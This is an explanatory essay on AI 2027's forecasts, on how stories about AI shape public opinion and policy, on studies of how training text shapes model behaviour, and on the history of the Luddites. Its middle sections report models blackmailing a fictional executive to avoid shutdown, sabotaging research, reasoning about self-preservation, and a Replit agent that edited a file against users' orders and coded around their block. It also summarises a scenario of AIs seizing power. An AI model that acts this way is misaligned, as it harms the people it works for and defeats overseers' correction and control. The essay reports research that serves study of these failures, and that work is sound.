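*AI 2027* tries to avoid the faults of fiction. Its stated aim is predictive accuracy, and Kokotajlo and colleagues prepared by running about 25 tabletop exercises and getting comments from more than 100 people. In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027, and China steals its models. The AIs then improve themselves until they are superintelligent. Signs of misalignment appear, and a committee has to choose between racing on and slowing down. If the company races on, the AIs gradually take over running the world and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it slows down, it switches to a safer method, which turns out to work.

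A panel beside the text shows forecasts as the story proceeds, and separate papers explain the reasoning behind them. This answers the objection that stories can't state probabilities, but only by putting the probabilities outside the story. On AXRP, Lifland said the writers tried to make the text as plausible as possible at its level of detail. For example, the AIs needed a particular goal, so the writers picked one that Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

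Lifland also explained why a scenario shouldn't simply choose the likeliest event at each step. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A story that always picks the likelier option would contain no extraordinary events, but there is about a 60% chance of at least one over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. A realistic story therefore has to include individually unlikely events, and critics can fairly call each of them unlikely.

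The second ending helps too. Lifland said that with only one ending, people might have thought the writers were more confident than they were. Planners often go further and write several scenarios. CFG, a European think tank, began its AI scenarios by identifying 25 parameters that could affect how the technology develops, as climate and energy planners do before writing theirs. Someone who reads several scenarios is less likely to assume that one of them will happen, though choosing which ones to write still takes judgement.

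The year in the title of *AI 2027* still caused trouble. It was the mode of the forecast, the year its writers considered most likely for superhuman AI. The median, the date with a 50% chance on either side, was later. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the mode even though the event will probably happen at some other time. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with a new median and so exaggerating how far the forecast had moved. It also reports that when *AI 2027* was published, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI better than the top experts at virtually everything, while Lifland's median was 2031.

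Kokotajlo's dates first moved later and then came back:

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2027 |
| April 2025 (publication) | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2028 |
| January 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI a company would keep over all its human programmers | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
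| August 2026 | AI a company would keep over all its human researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI a company would keep over all its human researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't a single series, but the direction is clear. The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last two come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In the November update, all the writers shared the forecast for researchers and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

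Readers can also compare the scenario with what happened, which they can't usefully do with *The Matrix*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Its prediction of $18 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion.

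Then progress sped up. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. Stated probabilities can be badly wrong, but everyone could see how wrong these were, and the writers published the miss and looked for its causes.

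These checks cover what people can measure early, such as revenue and the speed of research, but not yet the parts of the story that matter most to the argument about control. If AI does replace the best researchers in 2027, the scenario will have been right about the date, but that won't make its biological weapon any more likely or show that the AIs have the goals its writers gave them.

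## What stories about AI do to readers, officials and AI models

Stories can affect what people do about AI even when they are poor evidence about it. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, published a review of AI narratives with researchers at Cambridge. The reviewers went back as far as the golden servants in Homer's *Iliad*. They found that English-language stories tend towards extremes of hope or fear and usually feature machines with human bodies. They worried that such stories could create false expectations and distract people from more ordinary problems. The review came out four years before ChatGPT and is more useful as a history of the stories than as a measure of their effects.

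### Killer robots and public opinion

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a person deciding to, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction affects opinions of these weapons in a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and described the results in Good Authority. They asked which popular science fiction films and series respondents had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

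The label "killer robots" made no detectable difference to people's opposition, and neither did thinking about the films first. However, with about 500 people in each half, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of less than six percentage points. Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign against the weapons didn't depend on which name the survey used, though she thought the label did affect how the media covered the campaign.

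People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the difference was larger when they answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, since people who distrust machines may enjoy films that match their views. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, but it appeared only among the keenest viewers, a small part of the population. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words, though they may not have known where those fears came from.

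A whole film might affect people more than a few questions do. A team including the psychologist Markus Appel showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot had a clearer understanding of what humanoid robots are, which was associated with a stronger sense that such robots were relevant to them. Their understanding wasn't necessarily more accurate, since the robot was fictional. Still pictures seem to have less effect. In an online experiment with a national sample, images of menacing film AIs did not change support for AI by themselves, although images could make a difference alongside a written argument.

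These experiments mostly measure opinions soon after a single reminder or film. They provide little evidence about how a lifetime of such stories affects a whole society, because there is no similar society without the stories to compare it with.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

Stories could also matter by reaching a few powerful people. The best-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager hacks into an American military computer from home and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to The War Zone, Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983 and described the plot at length four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen. The Loop's *An oral history of how the movie ‘Wargames’ inspired Ronald Reagan’s cybersecurity* (2020) reports that the defence experts in the room tried not to smirk. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman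 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen.

Vessey looked into it and, according to FindLaw, answered that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan (2016), a journalist who uncovered much of this history, reports that Vessey had given the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham became the main author of NSDD-145, a 1984 directive on the security of government computers and the first White House policy of its kind.

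New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. That seems fair if it means the film prompted the question. Kaplan's account names the people who passed the question from one to the next, which is much stronger evidence than a president having seen a film before signing something. But most retellings rely on Kaplan's research, so they don't independently confirm it.

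*WarGames* deserves less credit for the answer. A small group of scientists had worried about such intrusions since the early days of computer networks, and American intelligence was already exploiting similar weaknesses in other countries. Without the film, somebody would probably have written a directive eventually, though perhaps a different one. Latham's directive put the NSA in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who didn't want a spy agency doing that, got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive.

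Reagan used the film well because he asked somebody to check whether a possibility it raised was real, so the policy rested on what Vessey and Latham found. The directive dealt with the hacking in *WarGames* but not with the military computer that can't tell a game from a war and tries to launch the missiles. In 1983 officials could inspect their networks for ways a hacker might get in, but no computer like the film's existed for them to examine.

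### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is much weaker. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that, among other things, required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. An Associated Press report on how he came to sign it, carried by Fortune (2023), mentioned that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

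Two days after the signing, another article in Fortune (2023) said the film had "helped inspire" the order. Reed had not said that, and his remark implies that Biden was already worried. The Independent reports that in the months before the order, Biden met his science advisers twice about AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned people from the industry. His administration had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, nine months before the film came out.

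Drezner uses the episode as his example in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. He can see why the reporters included the film, since readers know more about *Mission: Impossible* than about AI. The film may have made Biden more anxious, but nobody has identified anything in the order that would have been different without it.

### How a language model learns from stories

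AI models also learn from fiction, and researchers can study its influence on them far more directly than its influence on people, because they can train two models that differ only in their training text. A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. To predict the next line of a story about HAL, the model has to learn how such characters tend to behave. After pretraining, it can continue a text in the voice of HAL, a nurse or a pirate, but it has no settled character of its own.

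Developers then use *post-training*, a mixture of examples and rewards, to make the model behave as a helpful assistant. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, describe a theory that post-training assembles this assistant from characters the model has already learned. If so, some of the assistant's habits might come from fictional machines. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner worries that a model trained on many predictions that powerful AIs will have bad goals might adopt bad goals itself.

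### The blackmail test

A test that Anthropic published in 2025 seemed to show this happening. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the set-up, in which an AI with a goal to pursue oversees the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge. The AI learns from the messages that an executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

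The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Anthropic said it had not seen any blackmail there. But the similar rates across companies suggest a cause that isn't specific to Anthropic.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and hardly any covered work in which the model used tools, such as sending email by itself. They think that in an unfamiliar situation of this kind, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI character.

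In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This suggests that safety training had become partly attached to the character "Claude" and didn't fully carry over to an AI with another name. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name can't fully explain the misbehavior.

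The researchers also tried changing the model's expectations directly. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it some ordinary chat training. It misbehaved much less than a model trained without the stories, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. A larger mixture, combining stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave), reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

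Stories can show why a character makes a choice as well as what it does. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 stories that describe the character's inner life, such as how it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological detail mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

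The most efficient method didn't use stories at all. It used examples in which a user has an ethical problem and Claude gives careful advice:

| Training material | Tokens | Test | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | Average of three tests | Fell from 22% to 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's values | About 30 million | Average of three tests | About 3% |
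| A larger set of those explained examples | 85 million | Average of three tests | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | Average of three tests | About 1% |
| Constitution documents and stories | Larger than the 14-million-token story set | Blackmail only | Fell from 65% to 19% |

The last row uses a different test and starting point, so its 19% isn't directly comparable with the others. The effect of the advice examples is still impressive, because the AI in them is never in danger and never has to act. That effect also depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19%.

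Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. This result guarantees less about how models behave in other situations. Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero partly by training on scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios.

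### What the headlines left out

Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), reported that the company thought fictional stories online were the reason for the blackmail attempts. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), was similar, but the article quoted the technical study's more careful wording that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

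Anthropic was partly responsible for the confusion. It wrote on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text could include news, forum arguments and research papers as well as fiction. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the same post as adding that post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either. The headlines left out the role of post-training, which is the part of the explanation a developer can most easily fix. The Next Web also wrote that Anthropic's new stories put AIs in situations like the one in the test, but many of the stories were about ordinary conversations.

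The study doesn't establish that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good stories might improve a model whatever made it behave badly, just as aspirin can relieve a headache without revealing its cause. To find the cause, Anthropic would have had to pretrain a model without the science fiction and repeat the test, which would be very expensive with a model of Claude's size.

Another possible explanation is that the model worked out a reason to avoid shutdown from the goal in its prompt. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce some of the reasoning that led to blackmail, including the argument that the model's goal is to serve American interests and it can't do so after a shutdown. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, also gives a coffee-fetching robot a reason to avoid the off switch. The model might have copied it from a story or an essay on AI risk rather than worked it out. The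 effect of the name is evidence for copying, since changing the name doesn't change how useful survival is, but both explanations could be partly true.

### Changing what a model reads from the start

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used much smaller models to do the experiment that was too expensive to run on Claude. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, including hostile fictional machines such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% new documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

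The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios based on writing about AI safety. One scenario, drawn from a passage in *AI 2027* about an AI that designs its successor to be loyal to itself, tested whether the model would do the same. The new training documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from a textbook.

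| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives results when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The first two columns are good evidence that text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will act. The good documents had much more influence than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to questions they hadn't covered.

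The third row is harder to explain because it contradicts the simple rule that bad stories make bad AIs. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories and articles about bad AIs behaved better than the one that wasn't. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already been exposed to it. Timing also mattered, since models given the bad documents only near the end of their training still made bad choices about 42% of the time after post-training.

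This also isn't clear evidence about fiction, because the filter removed factual writing as well as novels, and the new documents included research papers and news reports alongside science fiction. Fiction alone did poorly when the team tried it. One collection, made up of out-of-copyright books rewritten to include a loyal AI, helped much less than the targeted documents. In its version of Huckleberry Finn, for example, Huck has a cheerful artificial companion. Long stories spend many words on scenery and other characters, and their settings can be very different from those where AI is used. Anthropic's better results with stories may be due to larger models, or to stories that explain an AI's reasons more fully.

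### How long the influence lasts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, comparable in size to o4-mini, and found much smaller effects. It describes training on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, followed by a long course of reasoning practice on mathematics and programming. The documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled them. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the models trained on stories about good AIs and bad AIs mostly scored about the same. On a version of the blackmail test, the model trained on good AIs behaved better than the one trained on bad AIs, but both did better than a model trained on neither set. The model trained on bad AIs scored higher than the one trained on good AIs on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare.

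A small amount of later training can also override what a model learned from earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a game in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens about following a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable, so the examples didn't show which motive was correct. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model made the fair choice 90% of the time. If just 164 of the examples favoured profit over fairness, that figure fell to 13%. The resulting model could still describe the charter, and its stated preference was for rules over profit, so asking about its values would have given the wrong impression.

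Other evidence suggests that material seen early in training can have a stronger effect. Minder and colleagues added short first-person comments about values to around 10% of their models' training documents. The models made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the comments appeared from the start of pretraining than when they appeared only at the end. This advantage grew from about 4 points in a small model to 19 in a larger one, which still had only 3 billion parameters. It also depended on post-training that matched the character in the comments. Late comments worked at least as well for helping models resist users who try to trick them into giving harmful answers.

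Much of this fits the explanation that pretraining matters most where later training gives little guidance. Claude 4 had little safety training for using tools, and in the trading game the charter's influence lasted only while nothing contradicted it. OpenAI's result fits less well, because its later training included no safety examples and the documents' influence mostly faded anyway. Practice at reasoning may itself change how a model behaves, or the documents may have been too narrow to give it a lasting character, but nobody seems to know yet why the influence faded.

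### Stories with no AI in them

Fictional people can influence a model too. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful at first but starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

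Models can even pick up an attitude that nobody in a story states. In another set of stories, an adviser helped with spreadsheets perfectly well, but the adviser's body language suggested a dislike of them. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet work when offered an alternative.

The model copied some characters more than others. After training on stories in which helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive ones often mentioned crows, it mentioned bees more often than crows in ordinary conversations. Characters who resemble the assistant seem to influence it more. If this also holds in pretraining, a story about a kind and competent doctor who quietly takes revenge might affect an assistant more than one about Skynet. That extrapolates far from the experiment, which used a concentrated dose of stories after pretraining, with no later training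 to dilute them.

### Influence is not prediction

If a model did learn blackmail from science fiction, that wouldn't show that the science fiction had been right all along. A false report that a sound bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money until the bank does fail, but the report still wasn't evidence of any trouble at the bank when it appeared. Similarly, a model that imitates HAL doesn't show that Kubrick and Clarke had discovered how intelligent machines behave. The objection to treating fiction as evidence still stands, though people forecasting AI's behaviour now have to count the stories among its possible causes.

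Changing a model's training data should help if it resists shutdown because it is copying fictional characters, but a model that had never read a story might still resist if survival is useful for its goal. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project expects the second cause to become more important as developers train AIs for longer on hard tasks. It gives the example of an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after its users had told it not to. When they blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get round the block, then tried to persuade them to make the edit themselves. The agent was trying to finish the job, so stories about evil machines don't seem necessary to explain what it did.

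Copying fiction also has limits. A model can learn from *The Terminator* how a cornered machine is supposed to act, but it doesn't gain that machine's control of missiles.

### Whether people should write fewer stories about hostile AI

Some readers of *AI 2027* told the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, that it shouldn't publish such scenarios in case future AIs learned from them. The project replied that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". In an experiment it cites, a Claude model trained on documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks did cheat more, but simple further training removed most of the effect. Anthropic's later study makes the claim about post-training look too confident, because the blackmail seems to have appeared where post-training was missing. One commenter had already made that objection.

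The argument about scale is stronger. One writer who abandons a story about a hostile AI will make no measurable difference. Tice and colleagues added five billion tokens about badly behaved AIs during the main part of pretraining, equivalent to 40,000 novels of 125,000 tokens each. Bad choices rose by only six points before post-training and fell after it.

Even if nearly everyone stopped writing about AI, the benefit might be modest. The filtered model roughly approximates that situation, and after post-training it made bad choices 28% of the time instead of 34%. Adding documents about good AIs lowered the figure to 9%, and didn't require anyone to stop writing. These are small models answering simple questions, so the exact figures may not apply to the best systems, but avoiding the subject looks like a poor method compared with the alternatives.

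If people stopped writing stories and scenarios about dangerous AI, fewer people would think about what could go wrong, and a ban on the subject would catch safety research as well as fiction. The AI Futures Project compares asking for silence to locking yourself in a self-driving car that takes its destination from everything people have ever written, then begging people not to mention Death Valley. Developers can leave a text out of training while people go on reading it, which makes far more sense than asking novelists to predict what a training program will do with their books.

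Writers have more reason to be careful when a document names a particular model. A future Claude is more likely to connect itself with a detailed report of Claude committing blackmail than with HAL, and one expert who spoke to the AI Futures Project was more worried about such reports than about scenarios. But researchers need to publish these reports so that other people can check the findings. Here too, the company that trains the next model is in the best position to decide whether to train it on them, and what other documents to include alongside them.

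## Who the Luddites were and what became of them

Unlike Skynet or the Blight, the Luddites were real, so people who use them as an analogy can get the history wrong. They were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines and threatened the owners. Most attacks took place between March 1811 and the spring of 1812, with smaller outbreaks until 1817. The Luddites belonged to several trades, which had different complaints about different machines.

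The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) tells the story of Ned as an apprentice in Nottinghamshire who knitted his stockings too loosely. When he was told to "square his needles", or adjust his machine, he flattened its works with a hammer. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, traces the name to a man who destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. By 1812 employers across the Midlands and North were getting threatening letters in Ludd's name. A 15-year-old in Gloucestershire, far from the main disturbances, signed himself "E. Lud" when he wrote to a clothier demanding better wages and cheaper grain.

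### Machine-breaking before 1811

Machine-breaking was already an old tactic. Griffin's first major case dates from 1675, when weavers in Spitalfields, in London, spent four days breaking and burning new looms that supposedly let one man do the work of nearly twenty. Workers also broke machines they had nothing against. In 1789 striking miners near Newcastle wrecked the gear at the top of a pit and smashed pumping engines at other collieries. Miners needed the engines to work deep pits, but breaking them stopped production. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of pressure "collective bargaining by riot".

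Framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked machines called frames, had been breaking frames for a century before the Luddites. In 1710 they broke the frames of a London hosier who had taken on too many apprentices. In the late 1770s, after Parliament rejected a bill to regulate their wages, they destroyed about 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them.

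When workers did object to a machine itself, how long they resisted depended a lot on whose job it took. The scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning, met some early opposition in Yorkshire, but people there soon accepted it. Scribbling was only one of several tasks that the men in a clothier's workshop did, so they still had work. In the West Country, scribbling was the whole job of specialist workers, who fought the engine for much longer.

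The closest precedent for the Yorkshire Luddites was in Wiltshire in 1802. Men who finished woollen cloth by hand went on strike, sent threatening letters and set fire to mills over two types of machine that could do their work. For several years afterwards, only the most determined factory owners used those machines.

### War, bad harvests and failed petitions

Britain was at war with Napoleon, and from 1807 the government's Orders in Council blockaded ports under French control. This angered the United States, which closed its ports to British ships in 1809. As a result, Lancashire's cotton industry and Yorkshire's woollen industry lost an important market. By April 1812 Yorkshire merchants and manufacturers had more than £1 million worth of unsold cloth.

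The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were also poor. Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task–scapes’ in 1812*, reports that wheat reached 126 shillings a quarter in May 1812, twice its average price in the 1790s. Knitters could hardly afford this. According to Knitting Together's *luddite frame breaking*, an average Nottingham knitter in 1714 earned 10 shillings and 6 pence for a four-day week. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, reports that a century later the average in the coarser branches of the trade was around seven shillings a week, when a loaf weighing about four pounds cost more than a shilling.

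Workers had also asked Parliament for help and got very little. In 1809 it repealed old laws protecting skilled workers in the woollen trade. Cotton weavers sent petitions, one of which supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. In an answer reproduced by the Victorian Web, a parliamentary committee deeply lamented the weavers' distress but rejected any interference with "the freedom of trade".

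### Three trades and their machines

| Region | Workers | Machine they attacked | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and neighbouring counties | Framework knitters | Wide stocking frame | Knitted a broad, flat fabric that workers cut up and sewed into cheap stockings |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who finished woollen cloth | Gig mill | Raised the nap, the loose fibres on the surface of the cloth |
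| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers | Shearing frame | Cut off the raised nap to leave the cloth smooth |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Mainly handloom cotton weavers | Steam loom | Wove coarse cotton cloth without a weaver's hands to drive it |

Most framework knitters rented their frames and owed the rent even in weeks when they made nothing. A good stocking came off the frame in one shaped piece. Wide frames had long produced pantaloons and other goods without trouble, but hosiers had begun using them to make "cut-ups", stockings with a seam up the back. The knitters thought these were shoddy and would ruin the trade's reputation. They also objected to wage cuts, to employers who paid them in goods, and to "colts", workers who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship. They wanted the old prices for properly made stockings. Many believed the law was on their side, because Charles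 II had granted their company a charter that allowed it to destroy frames making fraudulent goods.

The shearing frame threatened to end the croppers' trade altogether, whereas knitters could go on working beside wide frames if prices held up. Croppers cut the nap with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, which required great skill. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, notes that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth. But the frames were cheaper, and owners of small workshops felt they had to buy them to compete with the large mills.

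In Lancashire and Cheshire, inventors had been trying to make a commercially useful power loom since the 1780s, and by 1811 weaving coarse calico on one had become profitable. The weavers tried to negotiate limits on its use and failed. Binfield has also found documents showing that Luddites there acted to defend spinners, so the movement was not only about weaving.

### From Arnold to Rawfolds Mill

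The knitters began by disabling the frames they objected to. In February 1811, in the village of Arnold near Nottingham, they removed the frames' jack-wires and left them in churches, to be held until the knitters were treated better. The hosiers refused to give way. On 11 March a crowd of knitters protested in Nottingham, and that night some of them went to Arnold and broke 50 or 60 frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the summer was mostly quiet.

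The agreement broke down in the autumn. On 10 November Luddites attacked the Bulwell house of a hosier called Hollingworth. The defenders shot one of them dead, but the others got in, smashed the furniture and every wide frame, and left the standard frames alone. Attacks soon spread to Derbyshire and Leicestershire. When Nottingham's leaders raised £2,000 for rewards, the Luddites offered the same sum for information on people who spread false rumours about frame-breakers. At Arnold they put the remains of one frame in the village stocks.

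In Yorkshire the attacks began in earnest on 22 February 1812, when about a hundred men with blackened faces broke shearing frames near Huddersfield. Their leader then called a roll, and each man answered to a number. By early April most of the small workshops in the area had lost their frames or taken them down, leaving the large mills as the main remaining targets. On 9 April a crowd of perhaps 300 wrecked the machinery in Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, and two nights later the Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds.

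Cartwright had been sleeping in the mill for six weeks. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* puts the attackers at 130 to 150, against Cartwright, five soldiers and four of his workers. The defenders fired about 140 rounds in 20 minutes from behind stone barricades. The Luddites broke nearly 300 windows and almost got through the door before they withdrew. Two of them, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, died of their wounds. Neither man was a cropper, which suggests that the croppers had considerable support outside their trade.

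After this defeat, some Luddites attacked the owners themselves. They shot at Cartwright on 18 April and missed. Ten days later four men ambushed William Horsfall, another mill owner, as he rode home from Huddersfield market, and he died of his wounds. Horsfall had fortified his mill with cannon and had reportedly said he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. From then on, Yorkshire Luddites mostly raided houses for weapons.

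Events in Lancashire and Cheshire were more confused, because attacks on looms took place alongside food riots and political protests. In April a crowd of more than 3,000 broke into a steam-loom factory at Edgley, near Stockport. Over the next few days, two men in women's clothes who called themselves "General Ludd's wives" led a tour of the district, demanding food and money. At Middleton, guards inside Daniel Burton's mill shot five attackers dead. The attackers returned the next day with armed miners and failed to take the mill, but destroyed Burton's house. On 24 April rioters burned a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

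### The death penalty, the troops and the trials

A 1788 law already let courts transport frame-breakers for up to fourteen years, usually to a penal colony in Australia. In February 1812 the government proposed to hang them instead. One minister told Parliament that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". The poet Lord Byron asked in the House of Lords whether there was not already enough blood in the penal code. The town clerk of Nottingham, who opposed the Luddites, also objected to the bill, because his informers had told him they would stop helping if their evidence could get a man hanged. Parliament still passed it in March. Randall judges it as useless for prosecutions as the older law, though the threat of hanging and the arrival of more soldiers did change the mood in the Midlands.

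Popular accounts disagree about how much the Luddites destroyed and how many soldiers the government sent. The usual figure of about 1,000 frames is a fair estimate for the Midlands up to February 1812. It comes from people who lived through the events, including William Felkin, who later wrote the trade's history. But nobody can check it attack by attack, because the records often omit how many frames the Luddites broke. Roberts therefore counts incidents instead and finds 151 in the two main phases, 27 of them outside Nottinghamshire. Neither figure includes Yorkshire's shearing frames or the looms at Westhoughton.

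The government sent about 12,000 regular soldiers against the Luddites. Randall gives 7,000 around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire by May 1812. With local militia, perhaps 35,000 men were available. Historians say the regular force was larger than the army Wellington originally took to Spain and Portugal, which was much smaller than the one fighting there by 1812. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a textbook passage, repeats a well-known but altered version of this comparison, that the 12,000 troops outnumbered those the government was then using against Napoleon in continental Europe.

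The trials were spread over five years:

| Court | Main charges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nottingham, March 1812 | Frame-breaking | Transportation for five or seven men |
| Lancaster, May 1812 | Food riots, arson, illegal oaths | 8 death sentences, 17 transportations, 7 prison terms, 20 acquittals |
| York, January 1813 | Horsfall's murder, the attack on Rawfolds, raids and robberies | 17 hangings |
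| Leicester, 1816–17 | An attack on a lace factory at Loughborough | 7 hangings |

Randall counts five convictions at Nottingham, while Roberts and History Today count seven. The Victorian Web's statement that the men were sent to Australia for life must be wrong, because they committed their crimes before the new law passed, when the maximum sentence was fourteen years. The Victorian Web also lists six hangings for Loughborough, while Roberts lists seven, probably because it leaves out the leader, James Towle, who was tried first.

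Twenty-four people were hanged at York and Leicester, and eight more were sentenced to death at Lancaster. Not all of them were condemned for breaking machines. Half of the Lancaster death sentences were for food riots, and several of the York cases had little to do with Luddism. At the trial for Horsfall's murder, one of his four attackers gave evidence against the others to save himself. The jury took 20 minutes to convict George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith, who were hanged two days after their trial began. The other fourteen hanged at York were executed on 16 January.

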